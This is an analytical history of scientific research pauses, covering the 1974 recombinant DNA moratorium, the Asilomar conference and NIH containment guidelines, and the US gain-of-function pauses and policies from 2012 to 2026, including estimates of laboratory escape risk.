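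Two years later the technique became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described a method that could join DNA from almost any two organisms. Berg later said it was simple enough for a high-school class. Leading scientists grew more worried once people without their skills could do such work. Attendees voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and, by a smaller majority, to make their letter public. The academy set up a committee under Berg.

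### What the moratorium covered

The committee's answer appeared on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world not to start two types of experiment:

- Making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combinations already existed in nature.
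- Joining any DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids or other viral DNA that could copy itself.

For a third group of experiments, which would join animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria, the committee asked biologists only to weigh the decision carefully, because animal DNA often contains sequences similar to those of tumour viruses. The committee set no limits on other recombinant work, such as experiments with plant DNA. Grace's study says the moratorium delayed three types of experiment, but the committee asked people to defer only two.

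Animal DNA was arguably the least predictable material, since nobody knew what most of it did. Richard Roblin, one of the signatories, recalled that one argument for treating it more leniently was that precautions should reflect what scientists knew, and they had some idea of how a tumour virus might behave in a bacterium. Baltimore's reason was more tactical: people would readily accept the case against the other two types, but the case against animal DNA was vaguer and would have made the whole request harder to win support for. The moratorium therefore covered the hazards scientists could name and left the less definite ones to individual judgement.

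The committee said the experiments should wait until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

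Berg and the other signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen because of the moratorium.

### Why scientists complied

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that it was "universally observed", and Berg said the same. Nobody policed it, so the claim depends on the fact that no breach is known.

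The people best placed to do the experiments had signed the letter, which helped the moratorium hold. They included Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had developed the easier method, and several others who were already using it. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, thinks agreement was easier because the field was small, and would be much harder today with more scientists and fiercer commercial competition. The request was also modest, since it covered two classes of experiment and scientists could expect a decision within months.

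Most of these scientists depended on NIH for money. Baltimore told Grace that it provided more than 90 per cent of research funds at the time. On the day Berg announced the moratorium to the press, the agency's director promised prompt action on the committee's recommendations. NIH did not enforce the halt, so money cannot fully explain why people obeyed it, but anyone who broke it would probably have had to ask NIH for their next grant.

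Public money played a clearer role after the moratorium, when NIH made its guidelines a condition of funding. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he could not delay the guidelines to wait for an environmental review because the agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists". The voluntary halt had lasted seven months, but it might not have lasted for years.

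### How the meeting at Asilomar ended the halt

In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were scientists, but some lawyers and about 15 journalists also attended. The organisers planned sessions on the science as well as the risks, partly because they feared a meeting about risk alone would bore scientists.

Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, proposed engineering bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Berg recalled that this changed many people's minds. With such bacteria, researchers could make an experiment safer without first finding out how dangerous it was.

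On the last evening, lawyers described the legal risks the scientists faced. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a chance to speak, explained that scientists and their institutions could be liable if their work harmed anyone. The audience also learned that government workplace inspectors might have authority over their laboratories. According to Berg, some scientists "blanched", and those who had wanted to carry on as before now accepted that they had to recommend something.

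The organisers wrote a statement overnight and did not plan a vote, because they expected to lose. Brenner asked for one anyway, and no more than five or six people voted against any part of the statement.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work proceed, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Precautions should start strict and change as scientists learned more. The statement sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and described the containment each level needed. It still ruled out experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

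This satisfied, or at least promised to satisfy, the condition about preventing spread, but not the condition about evaluating the hazards. The organisers wrote that evaluating them had "proved to be extremely difficult", and that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world and even less about whether added DNA would help or hinder that survival. They did not know whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals or people.

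The weakened bacteria did not yet exist, though the organisers expected some soon. This hardly affected most experiments, because the new scheme allowed them to use ordinary laboratory strains. But most experiments with DNA from animal viruses needed weakened hosts, so biologists had to wait for somebody to build the bacteria, and for them the halt lasted well beyond Asilomar. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it, remembered a delay of a couple of years.

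### How NIH matched experiments to containment

NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar and spent most of 1975 arguing over three versions of the rules. When a draft that July appeared to weaken the safeguards, 48 biologists signed a petition against it. The committee agreed on the rules in December, after what Fredrickson called "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". Fredrickson then insisted on a public hearing, to the dismay of the committee's chairman, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) announced that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

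The guidelines combined two forms of protection, so that each could make up for a failure in the other. One was physical:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Also safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Also a steady flow of air into the laboratory, to keep microbes from drifting out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through built-in gloves, in an isolated facility |

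The other kind of containment was biological, with three levels for work with E. coli. EK1 work used K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human gut, and plasmids or viruses that were unlikely to spread. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the bacteria or the plasmids further and show in laboratory tests that the combination could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They could make the bacteria dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature, or sensitive to sunlight and bile. EK3 required the same evidence from tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

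*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains the rules for bird DNA. A biologist who chops up all of a bird's DNA and puts random fragments into E. coli needs P3 and EK2. If the biologist first purifies a single piece of DNA to 99 per cent and has evidence that it contains no harmful genes, either form of protection can drop by one level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once the biologist has isolated bacteria carrying one fragment from the original mixture, studied them rigorously and found no harmful genes, P2 and EK1 are enough.

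Random mixtures needed more protection because they were more likely to contain an unknown gene that turned out to be harmful. Like the minimum margin in nuclear plants, the extra protection allowed for problems that nobody had identified. But the engineers could look back at mistakes in nuclear data when they chose their margin. NIH's advisers had to rely on how closely a species was related to humans, whether it caused disease and whether it already swapped genes with E. coli. These were their requirements for random fragments from harmless sources:

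| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P4, or P3 with EK3 | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Bacteria that naturally swap genes with E. coli | P1 | EK1 |

Primate DNA ranked as the most hazardous because a gene from a close relative was more likely to work in a human body, and because primate tissue might contain viruses that infect people. No one had submitted bacteria for EK3 approval by January 1977, so experiments with primate DNA could go ahead only in the few P4 laboratories.

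The experiment that Berg had abandoned was also no longer forbidden five years after Pollack objected to it, though it was still very difficult to do. The guidelines allowed biologists to put DNA from an animal virus such as SV40 into E. coli under P4 and EK2 containment, or under P3 and EK3.

Six classes of work remained off limits, even in a P4 laboratory, because the harm would be too great if containment failed:

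- using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing microbes, or from tumour viruses rated as a moderate risk
- deliberately transferring genes for powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more severe or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they were not known to acquire naturally, if that could compromise treatment
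- growing more than 10 litres of organisms known to make harmful products, unless the advisory committee made an exception.

Britain's rules, written at about the same time, did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

### Cambridge, Congress and the courts

The agreement among scientists did not settle the matter for elected officials. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, even though NIH had just allowed it. Talbot describes a six-month moratorium, but according to one of Grace's sources, the council imposed a three-month halt and later extended it to six months.

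The council appointed a review board of people who knew nothing about recombinant DNA. Its members included a nurse, an engineer, a doctor, two people in social and community work, a professor of urban policy, and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under NIH's guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

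Cambridge is the best evidence that the conclusion reached at Asilomar did not depend on scientists' enthusiasm for their own work. People with no stake in the research heard both sides at length and reached nearly the same conclusion. But they started from rules that scientists had written, so their agreement was not entirely independent.

Several other towns, together with New York State and Maryland, made the guidelines compulsory. Congress considered doing the same nationwide, because NIH's rules did not bind private companies. Members introduced at least 12 bills by Fredrickson's count, and 16 by Talbot's, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

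In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another lawsuit tried to block an experiment that NIH had planned to assess the risk. If that suit had succeeded, it would have kept scientists from finding out whether precautions were needed, but the government won the case in March 1978.

### How the rules relaxed

By the end of 1976, NIH thought its guidelines needed revising. But they included no procedure for revision, so they hardly changed for two and a half years while the science advanced.

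The case for looser rules came mainly from specialists who had not been involved at the start. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Fredrickson conceded that the molecular biologists who wrote the original rules should have consulted experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Without those experts, the rules were too strict. The scientists who proposed making mirror bacteria in 2019 also had no such experts among them, and they overlooked a danger as a result.

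Revising the rules took two years, two public hearings and a 136-page proposal that NIH sent to more than 2,500 people. The new version took effect in January 1979. It exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and added a procedure for further changes. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. In January 1980 it relaxed them again for experiments with K-12, which biologists used in about 80 per cent of studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

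Talbot credits risk-assessment experiments with some of the scientific support for these changes. They cannot have been the main reason for the first change, because NIH proposed its formal programme of such experiments in April 1979, after the relaxed rules had taken effect. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, judged that the few experiments NIH sponsored left some central questions unresolved. NIH relied mostly on expert opinion about K-12 and on the growing number of experiments that had caused no trouble.

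### Did the caution work?

Talbot reported that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of different recombinant clones and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If there were 300 million experiments and all were alike, that record would put the chance of a detected incident below about one in 100 million per experiment, with 95 per cent confidence. But the experiments varied, and most were not the kinds people had feared.

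A clean record could mean that the precautions prevented disasters, or that there were none to prevent. If strict containment had been preventing many infections, they should have started to appear after 1979, when relaxed NIH rules let many experiments move to ordinary laboratories, but they did not. Biologists have also learned that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the combinations were less novel than they seemed. The strictest precautions were almost certainly unnecessary for routine work with K-12.

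That reasoning does not apply to the experiments that stayed forbidden or under tight control. Biologists have no long record of casually putting toxin genes into microbes that thrive in people, and success with K-12 is little evidence of what would happen if they did. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace about researchers who altered a mousepox virus in a way they expected to make it milder, but it became more harmful. Surprises like this led to the later disputes over gain-of-function research.

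Whether the moratorium was sensible in 1974 is a separate question. Berg said that most of the committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that none of them could put the probability at zero. A seven-month halt can be a reasonable way to make time to check a danger that is unlikely but severe. Grace tentatively gives the scientists the benefit of the doubt, because most of the relevant ones thought the concern was worth acting on. Fredrickson's admission that some of the most relevant experts were absent weakens this argument. Consulting infection specialists earlier might have led to a shorter list of deferred experiments, or milder rules in 1976.

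Watson came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. By 1979 he was saying that he would not spend a penny on looking for diseases caused by recombinant DNA. One later account compares his view to finding out that a jungle is dangerous only when a tiger eats you. People ordinarily learn about dangers from failures, but they can do so only if someone survives.

It is also unclear whether the precautions would have been good enough if the danger had been real. Church and others later tested the kind of weakened bacteria that the Asilomar agreement relied on. Many of these strains could not make some essential nutrient, but wild E. coli could. When the researchers broke open wild cells next to the weakened ones, the weakened cells survived by feeding on the contents. Both kinds tend to end up in the same places, such as sewers, so an escaped strain might have lasted longer than expected.

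Grace adds a simple calculation of what containment can achieve. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month, and better procedures halve that rate. The procedures halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month. Moderate containment therefore makes sense for the first organism, while the second should not be made at all. NIH followed that logic in 1976 when it ruled out six classes of work for the time being, though nobody calculated where the line should fall.

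The new technique had attracted biochemists who had never handled dangerous microbes. They sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and poured gallons of bacterial culture down the sink, which horrified people who worked with infectious diseases. The guidelines forced them to learn safer habits, which was a benefit whether or not the fears about recombinant DNA were justified.

### Scientists as judges in their own case

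Critics have long objected that the people who decided when to resume the work were those who most wanted to do it. Krimsky found that most of the scientists at Asilomar came from fields that stood to benefit, with few from the health sciences and none representing environmental interests. Berg noticed that people readily saw the risks in others' experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted to the same weakness, saying "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own work. He said he was able to raise the alarm in 1971 because his own research did not need the technique.

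Participants also wanted to keep the government out. Brenner warned repeatedly that if scientists did nothing, the public would condemn them and legislation might follow. When a group of plasmid specialists asked to publish its report in full, the organisers refused because they worried it might look like a minority opinion. Krimsky connects this to Baltimore's warning that others would take over the issue if scientists could not agree.

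Cohen and Boyer complained of the opposite bias. Cohen said people who opposed the restrictions were afraid to say so, and he compared the mood to a witch hunt. Boyer called the meeting a nightmare. So there was pressure on both sides, and the final rules were stricter than many of those present would have chosen. Journalists watched the debate, NIH held public hearings, and the Cambridge board reviewed the same questions again.

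These replies answer the charge that scientists gave themselves permission, but they do not show that the process would have worked against a serious danger. The scientists turned out to have overestimated the risk, so their wish to get back to work did no harm. Grace doubts that a shared sense of unease would necessarily have overcome the desire to continue if closer study had suggested a moderate but unproven danger, especially since some participants believed that nobody should ever restrict research. After 1978 NIH acted on part of the criticism. It expanded its advisory committee, at first made up entirely of scientists, to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment. University safety committees had to include at least two outsiders.

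### Questions left off the agenda

Baltimore opened the meeting by announcing that it would not cover human genetic engineering or the use of the technique in weapons. The organisers thought ethical questions would confuse the technical ones, and they believed they had no influence over germ warfare.

People had been raising these subjects for years. When Harvard biologists isolated a single gene in 1969, they used the occasion to warn the public about manipulating human genes. Yi shows that Mertz had also thought about the social consequences. As a student she had attended a course on how governments and others might use genetic engineering, and who would decide. Yi argues that the debate at Asilomar largely excluded views like Mertz's by reducing the issue to technical risk.

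Baltimore and Berg both defend the decision. In their view, scientists could agree about containment because they had relevant knowledge and a shared interest in finding an answer, while later meetings on embryonic stem cells failed because participants disagreed about religion and morality. This is a fair account of why Asilomar reached a decision, but it also means a meeting can succeed without addressing the harder questions.

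The case for discussing weapons looks stronger in hindsight. Church thinks the participants at Asilomar should have worried most about deliberate misuse. One working group there did call for a treaty to ban the military use of altered microbes, and Baltimore later asked the US arms control agency in a letter whether the existing treaty on biological weapons covered them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer such weapons. A voluntary moratorium among university biologists could hardly have stopped a secret military programme. Baltimore believes that natural microbes would still make more promising weapons, and that worry about artificial ones may have distracted people from them.

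### Patents during the pause

In November 1974, four months into the moratorium, Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA. The patent went to Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the call for a halt. Yi reports that Berg, who was helping to organise Asilomar, already knew of the efforts to patent the techniques. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell products made with the techniques. NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) records that Stanford asked the government to review its policy on such patents shortly after NIH issued its guidelines in 1976.

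The patent did not break the moratorium, which only deferred certain experiments, but it gave some of the people debating the risks a financial interest that the public did not know about. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control how others used the technology and so keep it safe. Yi finds little evidence that this happened. While racing to produce human insulin from bacteria, researchers at UCSF broke the rules that came out of Asilomar.

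Commercial interests may also have helped to defeat the bills in Congress. Berg credits Genentech, and above all its first public sale of shares, with persuading politicians not to prohibit a valuable industry. But that sale took place in 1980, when the main push for legislation was over. Fredrickson instead credits lobbying by scientists and their organisations in 1977 and 1978.

According to Baltimore, private companies obeyed every recommendation from NIH's advisory committee. Many people had expected them to ignore the guidelines, which did not bind them. Berg thought the companies had good reason to comply, because their plants stood among people's homes and a rumour of dangerous experiments could have shut them down. They could also afford better facilities than universities could. The breach that Yi describes took place in a university laboratory, where the rules were a condition of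 public funding.

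## What have the pauses on gain-of-function research achieved?

The recombinant DNA moratorium ended once biologists had agreed on containment. Since then there have been three halts to experiments that could make a dangerous microbe more contagious or more harmful. Influenza researchers stopped voluntarily in 2012, and the US government withheld funding for them in 2014 and again in 2025. These halts gave officials time to build a review system that did not exist before 2012. They did not settle how likely an altered virus is to escape and start a pandemic, and scientists still disagree about which experiments are dangerous enough to stop.

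The term "gain-of-function" is part of the trouble because it also covers many changes that have nothing to do with pandemics. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that this ambiguity complicated policy and public debate for a decade.

### The moratorium of 2012

More than half of the few people who had caught H5N1 bird flu had died, but the virus did not spread between people. By late 2011 two research groups had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. Both groups hoped to learn how bird flu might adapt to mammals, so that health agencies could watch for warning signs.

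Officials first worried about the two papers. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board, which could not block publication, recommended that the journals leave out details that might help someone make a weapon. In March 2012 it reversed its position, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by June.

Thirty-nine influenza researchers agreed on 20 January 2012 to a 60-day pause on any work that could make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). They also promised not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The pause was voluntary, though Fouchier acknowledged that the researchers feared the government might step in. NIH, which had funded both studies, said it would observe the pause too.

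The researchers wanted time for governments to find "the best solutions", which is too vague to check as a condition for restarting the work. Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, doubted that 60 days would be enough. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had sponsored the work, said researchers were concerned about leaving the halt open-ended.

The researchers extended their pause on H5N1 transmission research, but by October 2012 the leading ones had lost patience. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that governments had done enough. Yet their evidence showed that governments disagreed about the laboratory safety the work required. Laboratories that handle microbes work at biosafety levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced level 3 adequate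 for Fouchier's experiments, while Canada's public health agency had decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people needed level 4.

Forty scientists declared the moratorium over on 23 January 2013. They wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries" and were close to being met in others, so work could restart country by country. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Kawaoka had to wait because the United States was still writing its rules, but Fouchier planned to resume his non-NIH-funded work within weeks.

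Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and critic of such research, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* credited the moratorium with bringing closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions, but regretted the lack of a formal risk assessment like those in nuclear power. Kawaoka, by contrast, argued in Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* that the studies would improve surveillance and vaccines, and that "the greater risk is not doing research".

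The US rules, issued that February, set seven conditions for funding work that would make H5N1 spread between mammals through the air. Among other things, the research had to matter for public health, have no safer alternative, and take place in a laboratory that could manage the risks of accident and misuse. To keep the funding agency from being the only judge of its own plans, officials above it had to approve each project, and their refusal was final.

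The first condition, which Epstein considers the most important and calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, is that nature must be able to produce the same virus. If a virus would never arise naturally, preparing for it brings little benefit, and the only likely way it could cause a pandemic is by escaping from the laboratory that made it.

### The funding pause of 2014

Accidents unrelated to gain-of-function research led to the next halt. In 2014, US government laboratories admitted that they had mistakenly shipped live anthrax bacteria, found smallpox vials they should have destroyed or removed 35 years earlier, and contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1.

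If the best laboratories in the country could make such mistakes, they might also let an altered virus escape. The scientists of the Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had made a "quantitative, objective and credible" assessment. Another group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential. They added that risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately because research results are so often unexpected.

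On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new funding from all federal agencies for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. SARS and MERS are lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. Agency heads could exempt only urgent projects.

The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. The government commissioned the assessment that the Cambridge Working Group wanted, but work could resume regardless of what the assessment concluded.

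Gryphon Scientific, a private firm, delivered its analysis in April 2016. NIH had asked how likely an accident was (absolute risk), but the firm could provide only how much more or less dangerous one kind of work was than another (relative risk), as Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) of Gryphon explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*.

The missing information was mostly about people. Ritterson and Casagrande concluded that human error was the main source of risk. In their model, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But hardly anyone had measured how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Ritterson and Casagrande found only one direct source, a study of veterinary technicians bitten by animals at work, so they took most of their error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

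The United States did not keep a complete record of laboratory accidents or know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Ritterson and Casagrande admit that without absolute figures, the debate kept returning to how much risk was acceptable. They recommended a national system for reporting accidents and near misses without blame, like the one airlines have, and suggested that about $5 million a year for research and tracking would help substantially. The White House guidance of January 2017 did not adopt the reporting system.

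### Why estimates of escape differ so much

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, compares two absolute estimates of the risk that started from the same accident data. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleague Tom Inglesby estimated that each laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier argued that, with his own precautions, a pandemic would occur only once every 33 billion years.

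*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives a third estimate. It interprets the Gryphon report as implying a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with Ritterson and Casagrande's statement that the firm could not measure absolute risk. The study then doubles the figure to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplies the result by four, on the assumption that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States.

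| Estimate | What it covers | Average time between pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, laboratory data | One laboratory | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, NIH institute's data | One full-time worker | 170 to 2,000 years |
| Fouchier | His own H5N1 work | 33 billion years |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Accidents in the whole United States | 1,000 to 50,000 years |
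| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Accidents and misuse worldwide | 125 to 6,250 years |

A small yearly risk at each laboratory adds up across laboratories and years. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be about 13 per cent. It would be 1.4 per cent at a yearly rate of 0.01 per cent, and about four in a billion at Fouchier's rate.

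Two people can start from the same data and reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of millions, because there is little data on the steps that matter most. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that US laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010, and that a worker caught an infection in 11 cases. Nobody died or passed the infection on. But 11 infections without any spread would be consistent with a chance of spread as high as 24 per cent per infection, even if all the microbes had been equally contagious. They were not, and hardly any records exist for viruses like the ones Fouchier and Kawaoka made. Infections can spread from a laboratory, as SARS did in Beijing in 2004.

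Each analyst therefore has to decide how much a laboratory's precautions reduce the risk. Fouchier's precautions were much better than those of the average laboratory in the accident data, and it is fair to count them. But a long list of safeguards produces a tiny risk only if they fail independently, and one worker who panics or hides an exposure can defeat several. The point about model error in the collider reviews also applies here. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's argument was wrong and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure was right, the overall risk would be about one in 10 million per year, more than 3,000 times what Fouchier calculated.

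Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers also require some caution. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year, but multiplying the lowest probability by the lowest number of deaths gives 200. Even the lower figure is far above what the critics of the particle colliders considered acceptable.

Some critics care less about the exact size of the risk than about whether scientists need to take it at all. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, a founding document of medical ethics. They read it as allowing experiments that endanger human life only if the benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method could provide them. This argument can succeed even if Lipsitch's estimate of the risk is much too high. It is weakest where it assumes that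 safer methods can answer the same questions, which the virologists dispute.

### The reviews that replaced the pause

The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months, when the US health department adopted a framework for funding work on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The framework kept the basic design of the 2013 rules, including the requirement that the pathogen be one that nature could produce. A department panel would review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. The condition for restarting required only that the government have a procedure, and no new measurement of the risk had appeared in the 20 months since Gryphon's report.

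Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Critics think it reviewed so few because the funding agencies decided which proposals to send. Their main example is NIH-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which they consider gain-of-function research. That work continued during the pause and never went to the panel afterwards.

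Virologists, by contrast, complained that the reviews were slow and opaque, and that shifting rules delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Both complaints can be true, because a panel that sees few proposals may be missing dangerous ones while uncertainty keeps other scientists from applying. Nobody has counted the experiments that scientists never proposed, so it is hard to say how much useful work the rules prevented.

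In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a replacement that combined these reviews with older rules on research that others could misuse. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that it covers more studies than before, but fewer than the government had proposed a year earlier. Lipsitch gave the new policy an "A minus" in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Funding agencies would still decide which experiments needed the tougher review.

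Epstein found another gap in the 2024 policy. It required an experiment's benefits to justify its risks, but it dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. In theory, a scientist could have obtained funding to build a pandemic virus that nature would probably never produce, as long as officials judged the benefits large enough.

### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared to follow that policy.

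The unresolved origin of COVID-19 was a major reason for the order. Trump implied that gain-of-function research might have caused the pandemic, and his administration favours the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* reports that the CIA leaned towards a leak in January 2025, but with low confidence, and that many researchers see too little evidence for a leak or think the virus came from a market. According to Zimmer and Anthes (2025), the National Intelligence Council and four other US intelligence bodies favoured a natural origin in 2021. Governments tightened the rules without knowing the origin, which is reasonable if a leak was possible, even if none happened.

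The order told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China and Iran, and in countries without adequate oversight. Agencies had to suspend funding for such research in the United States until the White House revised or replaced the 2024 policy, which it had to do by 2 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered.

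NIH stopped accepting applications for such work within two days, and in July it announced the suspension of 40 projects. Few people were satisfied with the selection. Most of the projects involved bacteria or fungi, and very few involved viruses. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Ebright, who had praised the order as a "major step", told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had failed to report their own projects, and that dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been on the list. NIH denied a separate press report that it planned to keep funding the creation of new pandemic viruses, and said it strongly supported the order.

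September passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on drafts until August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. He recalled arguments over how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the rules on national security grounds.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The United States Government (2026) released its new policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines in two parts. First, the work must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

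- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- disrupting useful immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist useful drugs or other protection, or making it harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
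- creating or re-creating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot work properly, and trade losses in an important farm product.

Work that falls short of this definition but "could potentially" lead to the same results needs a review before an agency can fund it. Under the policy, "could potentially" means that experts would expect those results with a "non-trivial likelihood". If they consider the results possible but highly unlikely, the experiment needs no special review.

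These categories require the kind of judgement on which Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed by a factor of millions. The policy does not define "substantial risk" or quantify either threshold. A study of how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug might produce resistant bacteria, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the government would ban the study, review it or leave it alone depends on how likely that result is and how much harm the bacteria could do outside the lab. Under a footnote, officials should also weigh any contribution to new medicines against the possible harm, which makes the flat ban look more like a balancing test.

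Earlier rules relied more on lists. A 2012 US policy applied only to experiments that involved one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and might have one of seven listed effects. The 2014 pause named influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The new policy keeps a list of outcomes but applies it to any biological agent. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move towards judging research by its possible consequences.

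The change has an advantage, because a list cannot include organisms that do not exist yet. But a scientist can check a list in a minute, while even experts may be unable to predict the consequences of an experiment. The new definition also applies whether or not nature could produce the same agent, so researchers can no longer justify an experiment by arguing that it could.

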